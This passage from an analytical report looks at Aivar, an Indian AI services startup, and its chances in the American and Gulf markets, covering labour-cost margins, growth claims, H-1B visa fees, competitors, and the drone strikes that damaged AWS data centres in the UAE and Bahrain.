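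The obvious plan is to put a handful of people abroad and keep everyone else in India. Four engineers working for seven weeks would cost about $11,000 in salary at the Coimbatore rate and about $108,000 at the assumed American cost. Even if overheads doubled the Indian figure to $22,000, Aivar could charge an American client $54,000, half the American cost, and still have a gross margin of about 59%. TCS and Infosys have used this same advantage for decades, and Aivar would have it without any accelerators.

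### Doubling every quarter

Aivar has also said that it is doubling every quarter, without saying what is doubling. At that rate, 80 customers would become 1,280 in a year, and 100 employees would become 1,600.

The company's own targets are far more modest, implying twice the staff and two and a half times the customers. Even if Aivar reached both within a year, staff would grow by about 19% a quarter and customers by about 26%.

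It is more likely that something doubled for a few quarters when it was small than that revenue keeps doubling. Going from five customers to ten is much easier than going from 80 to 160. If revenue rose sixteenfold while the number of customers rose two and a half times, the average customer would have to pay more than six times as much, and each employee would have to bring in eight times as much. The targets are a better guide to what Aivar expects.

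They also imply about one employee per customer, slightly fewer than in January, as one would expect if the accelerators save work. But the figures in the later job advert imply as many as 1.5, so Aivar may have hired ahead of demand or won bigger projects.

### Selling to American companies

The American market has plenty of room, since most businesses in the Census Bureau's survey did not use AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's account of Bessemer's 2025 roadmap, the firm expected clients to want partners who can clean up messy data and connect AI to working systems without breaking compliance rules. Aivar offers this kind of work, as do many other firms.

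One of them, Avahi, looks a lot like Aivar with a two-year head start. According to Avahi's *AI Development & Systems Integration*, former AWS employee Jack Singh founded the company in July 2022. It is based in San Francisco and has more than 150 staff and mostly American customers. It already had an AWS competency in generative AI when it reached Premier, the top AWS partner tier, in December 2024. It became an official partner of OpenAI in September 2026 and of Anthropic in October. Aivar was advertising for someone to pursue partnerships with the same two companies.

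This is awkward because Aivar relies on AWS sales teams to introduce it to customers. An AWS salesperson in Ohio whose client wants an invoice agent could recommend Avahi, which has the higher AWS partner tier and staff in the United States. To be recommended instead, Aivar would need to charge much less or have already done a nearly identical job. The AI laboratories' own services firms are also looking for mid-sized American clients.

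Selling is also expensive. Bain & Company thinks services firms will be limited mainly by how well their client-facing staff adapt, because AI-led work needs people who can advise clients and manage more risk. If Aivar spent $400,000 a year on one salesperson and one supporting engineer in the US, the pair would have to win $1 million of work a year at a 40% gross margin to cover their own cost. At $54,000 a project, that is about 19 projects a year.

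Aivar could enter the US more cheaply through companies that already have American customers. Bessemer Venture Partners gives the example of Abridge, which writes doctors' notes with AI and spread through hospitals by working inside Epic, the records system that nearly every large American health system uses. Aivar's best-known client sells software to the logistics industry. If that client has customers in the US, it could sell them Aivar's document agents along with its own product, and Aivar would need few salespeople there.

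### Visas and a possible outsourcing tax

Indian IT firms have traditionally sent some engineers to America on the H-1B, a skilled-worker visa capped at 85,000 new places a year across most employers. Doing so has become risky and possibly very expensive.

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment for certain new H-1B workers coming from abroad. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against it in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states, according to *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (CBS News, 2026). An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling in July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs* (Sen, 2026) reports that Trump nonetheless extended the requirement to September 2027 while the legal fight continued. Employers therefore can't be sure what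 they will owe.

In August, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a second fee for every application that counts towards the annual limit, according to IANS's *US proposes $103,265 fee for H-1B visas* (2026). It would apply to employers of any size, on top of other payments, and the department expects it to have a significant financial effect on about 11,000 small organisations. The proposal does not appear to have become final by early December 2026.

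If both applied, one engineer from Coimbatore would cost Aivar $203,265 before she started work, about ten times her annual salary. Five engineers would use 22% of the round. Certain people already in the US on student visas are exempt from the $100,000 payment, so Aivar could hire Indian graduates of American universities without paying it, but the proposed fee would probably apply to many of them. Another visa, the L-1, lets a company transfer managers and specialists to its own American office, which Aivar would first have to open.

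The rules could also help Aivar. The White House says that H-1B registrations by the largest IT outsourcing firms fell by 92%, from 24,946 to 2,055. If those firms cannot send people to America, more of the work may move to India. *US H-1B fee proposal may slow Indian IT hiring, push work offshore* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) discusses this effect. A company with nearly all its engineers in Coimbatore would be well placed to do that work.

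I would not count on this much, though. Aivar relies partly on engineers who spend time at clients' sites, and the large firms have had years to build American teams. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main trade body, says its members have cut H-1B hiring and recruited more people locally, according to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Raises Alarm Over Proposed $103,265 H-1B Fee* (2026).

A tax on outsourcing would affect work done in India as well. In September 2025, Senator Bernie Moreno proposed the HIRE Act, which would charge American companies 25% of what they pay foreign suppliers for services. It does not appear to have become law. If it did, the $54,000 project would cost the client $67,500, still well below the assumed American cost. But clients might delay signing contracts while they wait to see what Congress does.

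### The Gulf before and after the drone strikes

When Aivar announced its round in January, the Middle East was an attractive market. The research firm IDC had expected 66% of Saudi organisations to increase their AI and digital spending in 2026, according to its *Turning AI Into Business Value*.

Much of the spending that makes headlines is on things Aivar does not sell. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, gave a local firm, solutions by stc, a $372 million contract for two supercomputers, as Carrington reported in *Aramco, solutions sign HPC deal*. That is about 81 times Aivar's seed round. UST, a large services firm, advertises its work on an AI computing centre in the region for a client with revenue of more than $500 million. Aivar's natural customers would be smaller, such as a Dubai distributor with more invoices than it can process.

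Gulf companies can also hire Indian engineers themselves, paying Indian salaries without Aivar's margin. The Dubai property developer Damac opened a centre near Delhi that it expects to employ more than 250 people, and planned a second in Pune, according to EnterpriseAM.

A local partner would make entry easier. EnterpriseAM also reports that CloudSEK, a security company from Bengaluru, signed a $3 million deal with the UAE's SeedGroup and will offer its software to Gulf clients. IIT Madras, a leading Indian engineering university, has a centre in a Dubai free zone that will start with six applied AI startups. Aivar could take either route, though the Dubai centre would put it near competitors.

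Buyers in the region often care where a supplier keeps their data. SquashApps, a software vendor and so not a neutral source, advises companies in the UAE to check this before they sign and to make sure the supplier has a local legal entity. The rules vary by country and industry. UAE law, for example, requires health data to stay in the country, with some exceptions. To keep data in the country, Aivar would usually build the system in the client's own AWS account, using AWS data centres there.

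The war with Iran made that answer much weaker. In early March 2026, about eight weeks after Aivar's announcement, drones damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one facility in Bahrain, according to an AFP story published by Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran a few days earlier. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

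AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. Spreading a system across several zones protects a customer from most accidents, but drones can hit several zones in one attack. In September AWS said it could not restore the Bahrain region, or one of the three zones in the UAE. Customers who had kept their only copy of some data in those places lost it permanently. Most affected customers had already restored their systems in other countries from backups or from data they could still reach.

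At that point AWS was still trying to recover resources in the other two UAE zones. According to Haranas, AWS said about new facilities only that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update "in the coming months".

Many clients can solve this problem. The Dubai distributor could run its invoice agent in an AWS region in India or Europe. The extra distance would hardly matter for paperwork, though it would add a small delay to Convogent's phone calls. A hospital that has to keep its records in the UAE has fewer options, and might prefer Microsoft's cloud or its own machines, neither of which Aivar builds on. Rivals are already selling to such customers. Doubleword's *GTC Europe 2025* (2025) announcement describes a partnership to supply "sovereign" AI in Saudi Arabia, which usually means systems under the customer's or country's own control.

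The strikes may also have created some work for Aivar. Companies that hosted everything in one country now have a good reason to pay for backups and a recovery plan elsewhere, and Aivar sells cloud migration and disaster recovery. But IDC says the conflict has brought more cost pressure and closer scrutiny of investments. Companies under that pressure may well pay for backups and postpone voice agents. If Aivar can afford to enter only one foreign market properly, the US looks like the better choice, despite the visas and the competition.

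### Progress since January

As of early December 2026, Aivar does not appear to have named a foreign client or announced an office outside India. It may still be selling abroad, because consultancies often keep clients' names confidential and a young firm can manage for a while with video calls and occasional visits.

Aivar's job adverts are mostly for jobs in India. An undated advert, *Senior DevOps Engineer*, offers a choice of Bengaluru or Coimbatore. It promises work on systems that "major global enterprises" use, but those could be the Indian offices of foreign companies. The job requires only three years' experience, including internships, so it is probably not the kind of senior hire that Aivar had in mind when it announced the round.

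The AWS Marketplace listings offer a slightly better hint. Aivar ends the titles of two listings with "IN", presumably for India. One is for a service for building AI systems, and the other, *AI Services*, is for its readiness assessment. Another assessment listing and the migration service don't have the letters, so Aivar may have prepared separate versions for foreign buyers. However, creating a listing costs very little, and at least one of the listings still gives an Indian phone number for support.
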